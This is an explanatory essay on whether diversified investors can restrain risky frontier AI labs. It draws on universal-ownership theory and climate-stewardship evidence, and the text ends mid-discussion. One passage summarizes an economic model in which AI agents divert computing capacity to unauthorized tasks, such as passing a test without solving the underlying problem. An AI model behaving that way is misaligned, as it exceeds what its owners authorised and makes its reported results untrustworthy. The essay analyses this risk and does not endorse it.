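# Can investors act as a check on reckless AI labs?

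## What is the argument, and which investors is it about?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also run frontier labs. Developing these models takes enormous computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for much of it with investors' money. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

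Some people who worry about advanced AI think this dependence could be a safeguard. A reckless lab takes risks with other people's safety that a careful developer would not, because the lab gains and others bear most of the loss. The people who own and fund such a lab could perhaps make it stop taking those risks.

### The case and the counter-case

The strongest version of the argument is that investors have a financial reason to want AI labs to be careful, and can act before any legislature does. A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars has to raise the money from investors, who can ask hard questions before they agree. A serious accident could destroy much of the value of the lab's shares through lawsuits, lost customers or a government shutdown. Many large investors also own part of nearly every other big company, so a disaster that hurt the whole economy could cost them more than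 the lab would ever earn them.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) defend part of this case in *AI Governance through Markets*, though they do not think markets alone can protect society. They emphasize due diligence, the enquiries an investor makes about a company before investing, because investors use the results to decide where to put their capital. A lab that expects these enquiries has a reason to act responsibly.

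The counterargument is that people buy a lab's shares for growth, and delay slows growth. Shareholders keep the gains if the lab wins the race, but most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026) that when a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will then have reasons to press the company. Tallarita was speaking two days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so this is a prediction about incentives with no track record yet to check it against.

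The argument depends mainly on two ideas, externalities and limited liability. An externality is a cost that a firm's activity imposes on others and the firm does not pay. If criminals use a lab's model to break into a hospital's network and the hospital pays to rebuild it, the hospital's bill is an externality of the lab's business. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose the victims of a much larger attack win $300 billion in damages from a lab with $100 billion in assets. The lab goes bankrupt, the victims never receive the other $200 billion, and a person who bought $1,000 of its shares loses $1,000.

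A formula that Tomei and colleagues use for the appeal of an investment shows where the externality drops out:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Risk-adjusted value (RAV) is E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return (how widely it might vary) and λ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. In an invented example, a lab expects $10 billion from releasing a model, with a standard deviation of $4 billion, and its investors have a λ of 0.5. The release is worth 10 − 0.5 × 4 = $8 billion to them. If it also imposes $9 billion of expected costs on hospitals and banks that will never recover the money, it is still worth $8 billion to the investors, though including those costs would bring the total to minus $1 billion.

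As Tomei and colleagues note, E(X) covers only private returns unless somebody deliberately adds the externalities. They also think λ is low when people are enthusiastic about AI, which makes investors more tolerant of risk to their own money at just the wrong time. Better disclosure would help investors estimate the $10 billion and the $4 billion, but it would not make them pay the $9 billion. That is why the argument relies so heavily on universal owners, investors whose holdings span nearly the whole economy, including the hospitals' suppliers and the banks.

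### Where the question came from

In 2024, a participant in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which mentors new AI safety researchers, published *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*. People often explained the race between labs by saying that investors would force executives to put profit first, even executives who knew the dangers. The author asked whether investors had that much influence. On average and over long periods, capital markets reward companies that seek profit, but in the short run investors regularly fail to stop even ruinous decisions. The author's example was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Investors' power over a lab's strategy for the decade might differ a good deal from their power over the decision to train one dangerous model.

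The post was a research proposal and offered no data. Its most useful idea was the author's suggestion, in a reply to a reader, that the labs might have removed themselves from investors' influence altogether. If so, investors could not restrain the labs, and the labs' executives could not blame investors for the race. Another reader thought formal rights were the wrong thing to study, since Microsoft apparently had no formal control over OpenAI during the November 2023 crisis but could still threaten to hire away its staff.

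### The investors and their means

Venture funds buy stakes in young private companies and count on a few large successes to cover their losses on many failures. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital both own part of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Sovereign funds invest a state's money, and the state may want access to the technology as well as a return. MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, is a partner in Stargate, which builds data centres for OpenAI.

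Strategic partners invest in a lab and also do business with it. Microsoft is a strategic partner of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are strategic partners of Anthropic. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of cloud companies, which keep a fee. Amazon and Google also sell competing models. If Anthropic slowed down, they would therefore lose money as shareholders and resellers, though they might benefit as rivals. They also supply Anthropic's chips, which gives them leverage over the company that no pension fund has.

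Index funds buy shares in every company on a list, usually in proportion to each company's size. Pension funds invest retirement savings, often through index funds. A fund that tracks an index cannot drop a company because it dislikes the company's conduct, so it can only vote its shares and talk to the company. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, reported that experts expected Anthropic to reach index funds and American workplace retirement accounts over time. Retail shareholders, meaning ordinary people who buy for themselves, bought in from the start. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for them. People who own only a few shares have little reason to spend time reading safety reports.

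Employees who hold equity are investors too. Anthropic's 5,300 staff hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, according to NPR. They see the work every day and are hard to replace, but a delay that lowers the share price also reduces their own savings.

These groups have six main ways to influence a lab.

| Means | Who can use it | How it reaches the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new money | Anyone whom the lab asks to buy new shares | The lab finds the money elsewhere, pays more for it or spends less |
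| Attaching terms | Large buyers in private funding rounds | A contract gives them a board seat, regular information, a veto or a lower price |
| Voting | Holders of voting shares | They elect directors and vote on shareholder proposals, requests that usually do not bind the company |
| Private engagement | Holders large enough to get a meeting | They press executives or directors directly |
| Selling | Any holder who is free to trade | The share price may fall |
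| Suing | Shareholders, sometimes only above a minimum stake | A court may award damages or order changes |

Refusing to buy new shares keeps money from a company, while selling existing shares only changes who owns them, though people often treat the two as the same. In Anthropic's listing, buyers paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Roughly $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders, who sold nearly 24 million of the shares, and Anthropic received the other $91.6 billion. If the buyers had refused, the company would have had that much less to spend on chips. But if they had all sold their shares the next morning, Anthropic would still have had the $91.6 billion.

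Selling shares puts pressure on a company slowly, by lowering the share price. To raise $10 billion, a company must issue about 120 million new shares at $83 each, but about 167 million at $60, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the business. A lower price also reduces the value of the stock that the company uses to retain employees. But an investor that sells gives up its vote and its place at shareholder meetings, probably to someone who minds the risk less.

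Refusing to invest puts more pressure on a lab, but only while the lab needs money and can't get it elsewhere. Besides the listing, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. With about $117.6 billion of new money, before fees, it can ignore many refusals. But its commitments to Google and Amazon are nearly twice that sum, so it may have to raise more.

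### Who owned the labs in December 2026

OpenAI was still a private company, having filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June and then postponed it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the company reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. New shares have since diluted the Foundation to about 22.5% and Microsoft to about 23%. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI's directors and can replace them at any time, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

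Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon held 14.6% of the company at the listing and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Members of the public can buy voting shares, but they cannot outvote the seven co-founders, who own a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the American regulator before selling shares to the public. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects most of the directors.

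OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Suppose its directors could release a model in March and earn an extra $2 billion, or test it until May. If they chose May, they could defend the delay by pointing to the public benefit, whereas an ordinary company's directors would have to argue that it was ultimately good for shareholders. But Anthropic's directors could also choose March and say they had weighed everything, because the law largely lets them decide how to strike the balance. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would discount the stock because directors have this freedom.

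The remaining labs are part of larger listed companies. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta owns its lab outright. Nobody can buy shares in these labs alone, so an investor who dislikes how DeepMind tests its models must weigh that against Alphabet's search engine and other businesses. A threat to withhold new money also has little effect on a lab funded by its parent company.

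### Four conditions

For investors to act as a check on a reckless lab, four things must all be true.

1. They lose from recklessness. Enough of the harm must reach their own wealth, in spite of externalities and limited liability, to outweigh what they gain from speed.
2. They can see it. They must be able to tell a careless lab from a careful one before the damage is done.
3. They have power over the lab. At least one of the six means must work on that company, at the time when it makes the dangerous decision.
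4. They use that power for caution, when they could use it for faster growth or a better price.

Many investors meet some of these conditions, but it is much harder to find one that clearly meets them all. A universal owner is the most likely to meet the first, but it may know little about a lab's safety tests and have little voting power. Amazon and Google know Anthropic well, but Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus only that they can see its prices and commercial terms, which are not enough to judge whether a model is safe. Employees can see the most, but they also have $232 billion that depends on the share price.

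The third condition is awkward because a founder who can resist shareholders' pressure to move faster can also resist their pressure to be more careful. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as safety required and said, in remarks reported by NPR, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure".

As for the fourth, OpenAI's investors showed in November 2026 that they could influence its terms. The company first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*), so the investors' gain was a cheaper share.

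## Why would an owner of the whole market want a lab to slow down?

Large pension funds and sovereign funds come closest to being universal owners, meaning investors with holdings across nearly the whole economy. *Universal Owners and Climate Change* (Gosling, 2024) traces the idea to a 1996 book by Monks and Minow and to work by Hawley and Williams. Hawley and Williams wrote in 2000 that such an investor in effect owns the economy and bears the cost when it runs badly.

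### What diversification cannot remove

Investors diversify so that one company's failure does them little damage. A saver who puts $1,000 into a single airline loses all of it if the airline's shares become worthless. A saver who spreads $1,000 equally over 500 companies, including the airline, loses $2. But if a recession takes 20% off every share price, both savers lose $200. Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, builds the theory on this difference between firm-specific and economy-wide risk. Buying shares in more companies does not protect an investor from economy-wide risk, so an investor who wants less of it has to reduce the risk itself.

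Sometimes the investor's own companies cause the risk. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, gives the example of a portfolio of oil companies and hotels. The oil companies' emissions contribute to climate change, which damages the hotels. If the hotels lose more than the oil companies gain from emitting, an investor who owns both would be better off with lower emissions, even though the oil shares would fall. Portfolio primacy is the theory that diversified investors will therefore maximise the total value of their holdings, even at the expense of one company.

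Condon's condition for when they should do so can be written as an inequality:

a × C < b × H

An investor owns a fraction a of a firm and a fraction b of other companies. If a change in the firm's behaviour costs it C and prevents harm H at the others, the investor loses aC and saves bH. When a and b are equal, they cancel out, and the investor should want the change whenever H is greater than C. A fund that owns 0.1% of every company should then want the same changes as a fund that owns 5%, though it has much less chance of getting them.

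Tallarita's definition of portfolio primacy rightly leaves out the fear that new regulation might hurt the careless company itself. A shareholder who owned only that company would have the same fear.

### Condon's BlackRock example

Condon imagines BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, deciding whether to force Chevron and Exxon to cut their emissions by 40%. In the example, the cuts lower each company's share price by 20%, and BlackRock loses $6.3 billion.

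Condon estimated the benefit with the economist William Nordhaus's Dynamic Integrated Climate Economy model, which links emissions to economic damage. Condon ran it once with emissions continuing as usual and once with 1% of industrial emissions removed each year until 2100, then added up the difference in damage over 100 years, discounted at 7% a year. BlackRock's portfolio would avoid $9.7 billion of damage, leaving it $3.4 billion better off after the cost of the cut.

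That margin would disappear if other oil producers replaced more than about 35% of the emissions that Chevron and Exxon gave up, because the benefit would then fall below $6.3 billion. Condon calls the example an oversimplification and says that a full answer would need a model of supply and demand. The gain would go to BlackRock's clients, whose money it manages, and BlackRock would earn only the fees on it.

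### The same calculation for an AI lab

The figures in this example are invented. A fund owns 5% of a frontier lab and 5% of every other listed company. The lab is considering delaying a model for more safety work. The delay would reduce the lab's value by $100 billion, but it would also cut by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that wipes $20 trillion off the stock market.

One per cent of $20 trillion is $200 billion, and the fund's 5% share of that is $10 billion. The delay saves the fund that $10 billion and costs it $5 billion, its share of the lab's loss, so the fund should want the delay.

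But rival labs might use the time to catch up and release equally dangerous models. If only a third of the risk reduction remains, the fund saves $3.3 billion, which is less than the $5 billion it pays for the delay. At least half has to remain for the fund to break even.

According to Gosling, critics of climate stewardship similarly object that when listed oil companies cut back, private and state-owned producers can expand. (Stewardship is an investor's use of votes, meetings and public statements to change how a company is run.) One difference with AI is that the fund may own some of the rivals. Suppose $60 billion of the value the lab loses goes to Alphabet and Meta. The fund gets 5% of that back, or $3 billion, so the delay costs it only $2 billion, which a saving of $3.3 billion would more than cover. The fund gets nothing back if the business goes to a lab whose shares it can't buy.

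Delay also costs companies that don't build frontier models. Chip makers sell fewer chips, cloud companies rent out less computing power and other businesses wait longer for a useful product. If they lose $120 billion between them, the fund's share is $6 billion. The delay now costs it $11 billion in total, which is more than the $10 billion it saves, even if no rival catches up. The condition with these additions is:

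a × C + b × G < b × k × p × L

G is the gain from AI that the fund's other companies lose because of the delay. L is the market loss in a disaster, p is the reduction in the disaster's probability, and k is the fraction of that reduction that remains despite competition. I don't know of reliable figures for G, k or p, and the answer can change depending on which plausible guesses are used.

Chip and cloud companies could also lose a lot from an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant, could devastate the whole industry. If one lab's accident led governments to restrict every lab, a fund that owned the whole AI industry would lose money on all of its AI shares. This loss is much smaller than $20 trillion, but it is easier to imagine because it only requires the public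 to turn against AI.

### Why separate investors may build too much

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a related problem mathematically. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, and the agents divert some of it to tasks the owners did not authorise, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more capacity the agents divert across the economy, the higher the chance of a loss that destroys part of everyone's output.

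Each investor in the model is too small to change that chance, so each one ignores its own contribution, and together they may build too much AI capacity. When the economy has a single sector, a small coordinated cut in capacity can make people better off. A universal owner might help bring about such a cut, because it is large enough to treat the probability of the loss as something it can change.

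However, Pinter gives an example with two sectors, software and consumer devices, that reverses this result. Extra AI capacity in the device sector increases the supply of devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Because the AI agents at software firms care partly about their firms' profits, the higher price leads them to do more useful work and divert less, and total diversion falls. An investor that persuaded device makers to cut their AI capacity could therefore increase the risk it was trying to reduce.

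Condon anticipated this difficulty, noting that investors would ideally need a model of the whole economy, though no perfect one exists. Pinter's model is deliberately simple, and the parameter values for its one-sector version came from asking frontier AI models for plausible numbers, so it is better evidence of which effects are possible than of how large they are.

Another of Pinter's results might be more useful to a universal owner. If firms together move a little spending from AI capacity to verification (checks that reduce the agents' incentive to divert), welfare can rise without any loss of useful production. An investor who accepted this might ask every lab to spend somewhat less on chips and more on verification, rather than ask one lab to stop.

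### Gosling's double test

Gosling proposes two tests for whether universal ownership justifies action on a particular issue.

1. There must be a credible, evidence-based path from reducing the risk to better risk-adjusted returns for the whole portfolio.
2. There must be evidence that investors have the tools to reduce the risk without exposing their clients to excessive costs and risks.

The tests matter because, in most countries, the law bars people who manage other people's savings from giving up returns for a social goal unless the savers have clearly agreed to it. Universal ownership offers a way round this restriction by treating the social goal as a way to earn more money overall, but this works only if pursuing the goal really does raise overall returns.

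Gosling applied the two tests to the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C and found that the goal had problems with both. It is uncertain whether that limit would maximise a portfolio's returns, and research suggests that investors have very little influence over the climate. Gosling still thinks runaway warming would be bad enough that investors could adopt more modest climate goals in good faith.

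A large enough AI disaster would hurt a diversified portfolio. Official bodies have also begun to treat AI as a market-wide risk. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the European financial system, issued a warning about frontier models in 2026, according to Norges Bank, Norway's central bank.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about the chance of catastrophe from 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year period. Their combined judgments put that chance above 5% for every risk, and above 10% for five of them, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. According to the study, biases may have inflated these numbers.

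But a pension fund trustee deciding whether to press a lab for a three-month delay needs to know how much the delay would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. A trustee who accepts that the total chance is 10% still doesn't know how much of it the delay would remove. On the current evidence, I think a general concern about AI passes the first test, but a demand that one lab delay one model probably doesn't.

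The second test depends on investors' powers over each lab, and company law is an obstacle even where they have votes. Directors owe their duties to their own company, and Gosling points out that they can't justify harming its long-term prospects by saying that their shareholders will gain elsewhere. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic have somewhat more room than those of Alphabet and Meta, because the first two are public benefit corporations.

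On climate, Gosling recommends that investors support good public policy, and this seems even more sensible for AI. If only one lab delays, rivals may undo most of the benefit, but a law that makes every lab do the same safety work moves k in the inequality closer to 1. Some asset managers already talk in these terms. For example, Federated Hermes' *Stewardship 2026 Outlook* (2025) names AI as a major theme and argues that stewardship by universal owners must include helping to shape policy.

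### Tallarita's four limits

Tallarita's 2021 summary of *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* gives four reasons to expect index funds to do little about climate change: skewed portfolios, mispricing, the incentives of fund managers, and companies beyond the funds' reach. The full article, published in 2023, groups these into three. All four reasons apply to AI, but some apply better than others.

#### Skewed portfolios

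Index funds own only part of the economy. Tallarita found that the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds get only 8% of their revenue from India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, which have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output. Even in the United States, public companies contributed just over a quarter of GDP in 2019. If a cyberattack shut down schools, family businesses and public hospitals, much of the damage would fall outside any share portfolio.

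The skew is probably worse for AI, because index funds usually own a larger share of the largest companies, many of which sell AI or the equipment for it. If, in the invented example, the fund owns 5% of the lab but only 2% of everything else, the delay still costs it $5 billion but now saves it only $4 billion.

Some investors deliberately hold a smaller share of AI stocks than the market does. CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension money, is "knowingly underweight" AI in its American shares, according to JBizNews' *Canada Pension Boss Warns On AI-Fueled Valuations As Stocks Keep Rising*. It would lose less than most funds if AI slowed down. But its stated reason is that a few technology companies make up too much of the market, and the decision has reduced its returns as their shares have risen.

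#### Mispricing and discounting

Tallarita cites a survey in which most investment managers thought that share prices understated climate risk. If so, a fund that reduces the risk gets little reward, because prices never fully reflected it. The same may be true of AI. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues write in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that investors "have priced speed, not risk". If investors think the chance of a $20 trillion disaster is zero, cutting the true chance by one percentage point will not raise any share price. The fund's next annual report will show a $5 billion loss on the lab and no gain to offset it.

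Large investors do model one AI risk, a fall in AI shares. IPE reported that Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's 21 trillion kroner sovereign fund, had warned of a market correction in AI-related shares. An analyst told DW that the manager's stress test showed a possible loss of around 18% of the entire fund. An investor worried about this might oppose a delay, because bad news about a lab's next model could start the correction.

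Discounting is a separate problem. Investors value $100 in ten years at less than $100 today, because money they invest now should grow. Most experts think society should discount climate damage at between 1% and 3% a year, but stock market investors use about 7%, so they give far less weight to damage that is decades away.

Tallarita imagines a fund that owns 1% of the economy and could prevent $1 trillion of climate losses in 2150. Its share of the benefit is $10 billion. At a discount rate of 2%, the fund would pay up to $777 million today to get it. At 7%, it would pay no more than $1.6 million. (The 2023 article starts the clock two years later, which changes the figures to $809 million and $2 million.)

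The example is extreme because the whole benefit arrives more than a century from now. Condon also used a discount rate of 7%, and the BlackRock example still came out positive.

For AI, the effect of discounting may be quite small, because many of the harms that people worry about could happen within a few years. The experts in the 2026 survey were judging a period of five years. To discount a sum over five years, one divides it by 1.02 five times at a rate of 2%, or by 1.07 five times at 7%:

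| When the benefit arrives | Value today of $10 billion at 2% | Value today of $10 billion at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | $9.1 billion (a factor of about 0.91) | $7.1 billion (a factor of about 0.71) |
| In 129 years, as in Tallarita's example | $777 million | $1.6 million |

In the invented AI example, the fund would save $7.1 billion even at the higher discount rate, more than the $5 billion it pays. Discounting is therefore a weak objection here, although it greatly weakens the case for climate stewardship. It matters more for people who expect the worst dangers from AI to arrive in 50 years.

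#### Fund managers' own incentives

Index fund managers don't own the money they invest. They compete by charging low fees, so they have little to spend on studying AI safety. Suppose a manager charges 0.05% a year and persuades a lab to do something that makes the manager's clients $10 billion richer. The manager earns an extra $5 million a year. Its competitors' clients also get richer, though the competitors paid nothing.

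*Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* proposes calling these companies "universal managers", to distinguish them from the pension funds and other universal owners whose money they invest. The distinction is useful because their interests can differ. A manager may run a global fund that would gain from a delay and a technology fund that would lose from it. Condon notes that managers customarily vote all their funds' shares the same way, so one group of clients would suffer. A pension fund that pays all its members from one pool doesn't have this conflict, so Gosling expects the real motive for slowing a lab down to come from asset owners.

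In the 2023 article, Tallarita assumes that managers generally act in their clients' interests and still reaches a pessimistic conclusion about climate. The argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on managers being lazy or selfish.

#### Companies beyond reach

Many of the companies that matter most for the climate are private, state-owned or have a dominant shareholder. Tallarita found that, among the oil, gas and coal companies in a broad global share index, those with an insider who owned more than 20% made up 61% of the total value. Such insiders often have much of their wealth in one company, so they are unlikely to sacrifice its profits to benefit other people's portfolios.

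Several frontier labs are similarly hard for shareholders to influence. OpenAI is private, and Anthropic's founders can outvote the public shareholders on general matters. A fund that owns such a lab only indirectly can have a much stronger reason to want caution than a direct shareholder does, but almost no way to bring it about. Suppose the lab in the example is private and the fund's only stake in it comes from owning 5% of a listed company that holds 23% of the lab, which is roughly Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. The fund then owns about 1.2% of the lab and would lose only about $1.2 billion from the delay, while still saving $10 billion.

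### A fund can only lose its portfolio

A more basic problem is that a fund can't lose more than its investments are worth. A fund that owns 5% of a $20 trillion market would lose $1 trillion if AI killed everybody, and the same amount if AI caused a financial collapse that made all shares worthless but that everybody survived. A strictly financial calculation treats these two outcomes as equally bad.

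To see how much this leaves out, suppose that each human life is worth just $1 million. The lives of 8 billion people are worth $8,000 trillion, or 400 times the value of the market. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth $80 trillion to humanity. It would be worth $200 billion to all the world's shareholders together if they counted only their shares, so they would reject any delay that cost them more than that.

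Tallarita describes a milder version of the problem in the case of climate change. Research projects that poor countries will suffer disproportionately through deaths, while rich countries will mostly pay to adapt. The value of a share portfolio reflects the cost of adapting much better than it reflects the deaths.

The gains from AI have no similar cap. Suppose that developing AI quickly has a 90% chance of doubling the fund's $1 trillion portfolio and a 10% chance of destroying it along with everyone alive. The fund's expected wealth is then $1.8 trillion, with a standard deviation of $0.6 trillion. By the formula for risk-adjusted value that Tomei and colleagues use, with the investor's dislike of uncertainty set at 0.5, the gamble is worth 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = $1.5 trillion. That is more than the fund has now, so by this measure it should accept, though most of the people whose pensions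 it pays would presumably refuse.

A pension fund's members could ask it to consider their lives as well as their savings. Gosling distinguishes universal ownership from a theory, promoted by Hart and Zingales, that companies and investors should serve everything shareholders care about, not just money. A pension fund could act on that theory if its members had given it clear instructions. Without them, its trustees would usually have to show a financial benefit.

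### Little research on catastrophic AI risk

Little work from 2025 or 2026 applies universal ownership directly to catastrophic AI risk, though the idea that AI is a risk to the whole market is older. Gosling notes that a 2021 book by Lukomnik and Hawley lists AI among systemic risks, along with deforestation, gender diversity and mining safety. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho of Norges Bank Investment Management wrote of "severe and uncharted risks" to companies and to the people their activities affect. An investor can't work out from such a list or statement how much profit to give up.

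Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest to applying the theory. They point out that the largest funds own nearly every big company as well as the AI developers, and that these companies now use AI to set prices, approve loans, hire staff and diagnose patients. A faulty system can repeat a wrong decision a million times before anyone notices, and a fund that owns all the companies has no hedge against that. They want investors to ask who inside each company can stop the system. This is a good argument for caution at the companies that use AI, whose ordinary mistakes would lose the fund money. It has much less bearing on whether the fund should pay for a lab to delay a model that might cause a catastrophe.

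Pinter models a kind of catastrophe, but the investors in that model are small and separate. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) describes how some pension funds and asset managers have begun to respond to AI risks through voting policies, written expectations and meetings with companies. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of G, k and p for a real fund and lab, so the best evidence on whether universal owners behave as the theory predicts still comes from climate change.

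## Did diversified owners change what polluting companies did?

Climate change gave universal owners an unusually good chance to act on the theory. It harms almost every portfolio, its main cause is greenhouse gas emissions, which can be measured, and a fairly small number of companies produce the fuels responsible for much of those emissions. From 2017, many of the world's largest investors worked together to try to change those companies. They won many promises and, at ExxonMobil, three board seats, but there is much less evidence that they reduced emissions.

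### Climate Action 100+

In December 2017, 225 investors managing $26.3 trillion launched Climate Action 100+, a coalition to press the largest corporate emitters. According to its *Global investors launch new initiative to drive action on climate change* (2017), the coalition asked companies to make their boards accountable for climate risk, cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and tell investors more about their exposure to climate change. Each member promised to engage with at least one company a year.

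A coalition lets investors share the cost of persuading companies. BlackRock joined one, Climate Action 100+, in January 2020, according to the coalition's *How we got here*. By 2023 the coalition had more than 700 members with about $68 trillion in assets, though that total counts some money twice. Hastreiter (2025) calculated in *Can investor coalitions drive corporate climate action?* that members together held an average of 4% of the target companies' shares in 2017 and 19.5% in 2023.

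The coalition chose its first 100 targets by the size of their emissions. Six months later it added 61 more, including Walmart and BMW, without publishing a clear rule for choosing them.

### More ambitious targets, but no measurable cut in emissions

Hastreiter compared the target companies with other large polluters in the same industries, before and after the launch. If both groups cut emissions by 10%, the coalition's estimated effect is zero, because the targets would probably have made the same cut without it.

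To measure disclosure, Hastreiter used a language model to count the sentences about climate in 425 companies' annual reports. To measure emissions, Hastreiter used the carbon intensity of 226 companies up to 2022. Carbon intensity is emissions per unit of output, such as a tonne of steel, and it included emissions from customers' use of the product where these mattered, as they do for oil. Hastreiter also calculated what each company's intensity would be in 2025, 2035 and 2050 if it met its own targets. The intensity results are in standard deviations, which show how far a company moved compared with the usual spread within its industry.

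| What Hastreiter measured | Change at target companies relative to the others | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Climate content of annual reports | 0.17 percentage points more | No |
| Actual carbon intensity | 0.00 standard deviations | No |
| Intensity promised for 2025 | 0.06 lower | No |
| Intensity promised for 2035 | 0.30 lower | Yes |
| Intensity promised for 2050 | 0.66 lower | Yes |

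The companies promised more for the years when their current executives would probably have retired. The estimate for actual intensity has a margin of error of about 0.1 standard deviations either way, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large effect from the coalition.

Even the effect on promises may not be entirely due to the coalition. It came mainly from the 61 companies that investors picked by judgement. Among the original 100, the effect on 2050 targets was smaller and only marginally significant. Investors may have picked companies that were about to set tougher targets anyway. Hastreiter's more charitable explanation is that investors have limited time and sensibly spend it on companies that might listen.

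Hastreiter found no good evidence that the coalition had more effect where its members owned more of the company. This counts against the view that investors' influence grows with their combined holdings.

Hastreiter cites a more positive 2025 study by Chuah and colleagues, who found that target companies did reduce their carbon intensity, especially in countries with more climate laws. But they measured emissions against revenue and left out emissions from customers' use of the companies' products. When the oil price jumps, an oil company's emissions per dollar of revenue fall even if it sells just as much oil.

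The coalition may also have needed more time. Its launch statement asked for lower emissions, but Hastreiter says that its early meetings focused on targets and that it did not explicitly ask for actual reductions until 2023. That year, Shell and BP weakened their targets.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

Investors had some success with Exxon before the best-known campaign. At Exxon's 2017 annual meeting, BlackRock voted against two directors because the company did not let its directors discuss climate strategy with shareholders. Exxon then allowed these discussions, according to *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues, 2020).

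In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm in San Francisco, announced that it would nominate four people to Exxon's 12-member board. It owned about 0.02% of Exxon, worth roughly $40 million. Its argument was mostly about money. The firm said Exxon had spent heavily on projects that earned too little, its shares had done worse than its rivals' for years, and its outside directors had almost no experience in the energy industry. It also said Exxon had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. Exxon's $22 billion loss in 2020 helped the campaign.

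Exxon fought the campaign and appointed new directors of its own. California's teachers' pension fund backed Engine No. 1 early, but BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held about a fifth of the shares and could decide the result. On 26 May 2021 BlackRock voted for three of Engine No. 1's four candidates, and Vanguard and State Street voted for two each. Shareholders elected Gregory Goff, who had run an oil refiner, and Kaisa Hietala, who had built up a renewable fuels business. A week later the final count showed that they had also elected a third candidate, Alexander Karsner, a former US energy official.

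In January 2022 Exxon announced an ambition to reach net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. This excluded the far larger emissions from customers burning its oil and gas. Exxon produced around 3.7 million barrels a day from 2021 to 2023, counting gas as its energy equivalent in oil. Production reached about 4.3 million in 2024, after Exxon bought the shale producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. Some of the increase was oil and gas that Pioneer's wells were already producing, but Exxon also planned to produce 5.4 million barrels a day by 2030.

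Exxon's capital spending rose from about $17 billion in 2021 to about $28 billion in 2024. Exxon had abandoned much larger spending plans a week before Engine No. 1 announced its campaign, after the pandemic had sharply lowered the oil price, so the campaign can't explain much of the earlier restraint. In December 2025 Exxon cut its planned spending on lower-emission projects through 2030 from $30 billion to about $20 billion.

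The campaign showed that a tiny shareholder can replace directors at one of the world's largest companies if the index fund managers support it. But the managers agreed that Exxon needed better directors, not that it should sell less oil. Nobody at the 2021 meeting asked shareholders to vote for a sacrifice like the one in Condon's BlackRock example.

### Did larger index fund stakes lead to lower emissions?

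Ormazabal and colleagues tested whether a larger combined stake held by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was followed by lower emissions the next year. Their data covered many more companies, with 42,193 annual observations from 24 countries between 2005 and 2018.

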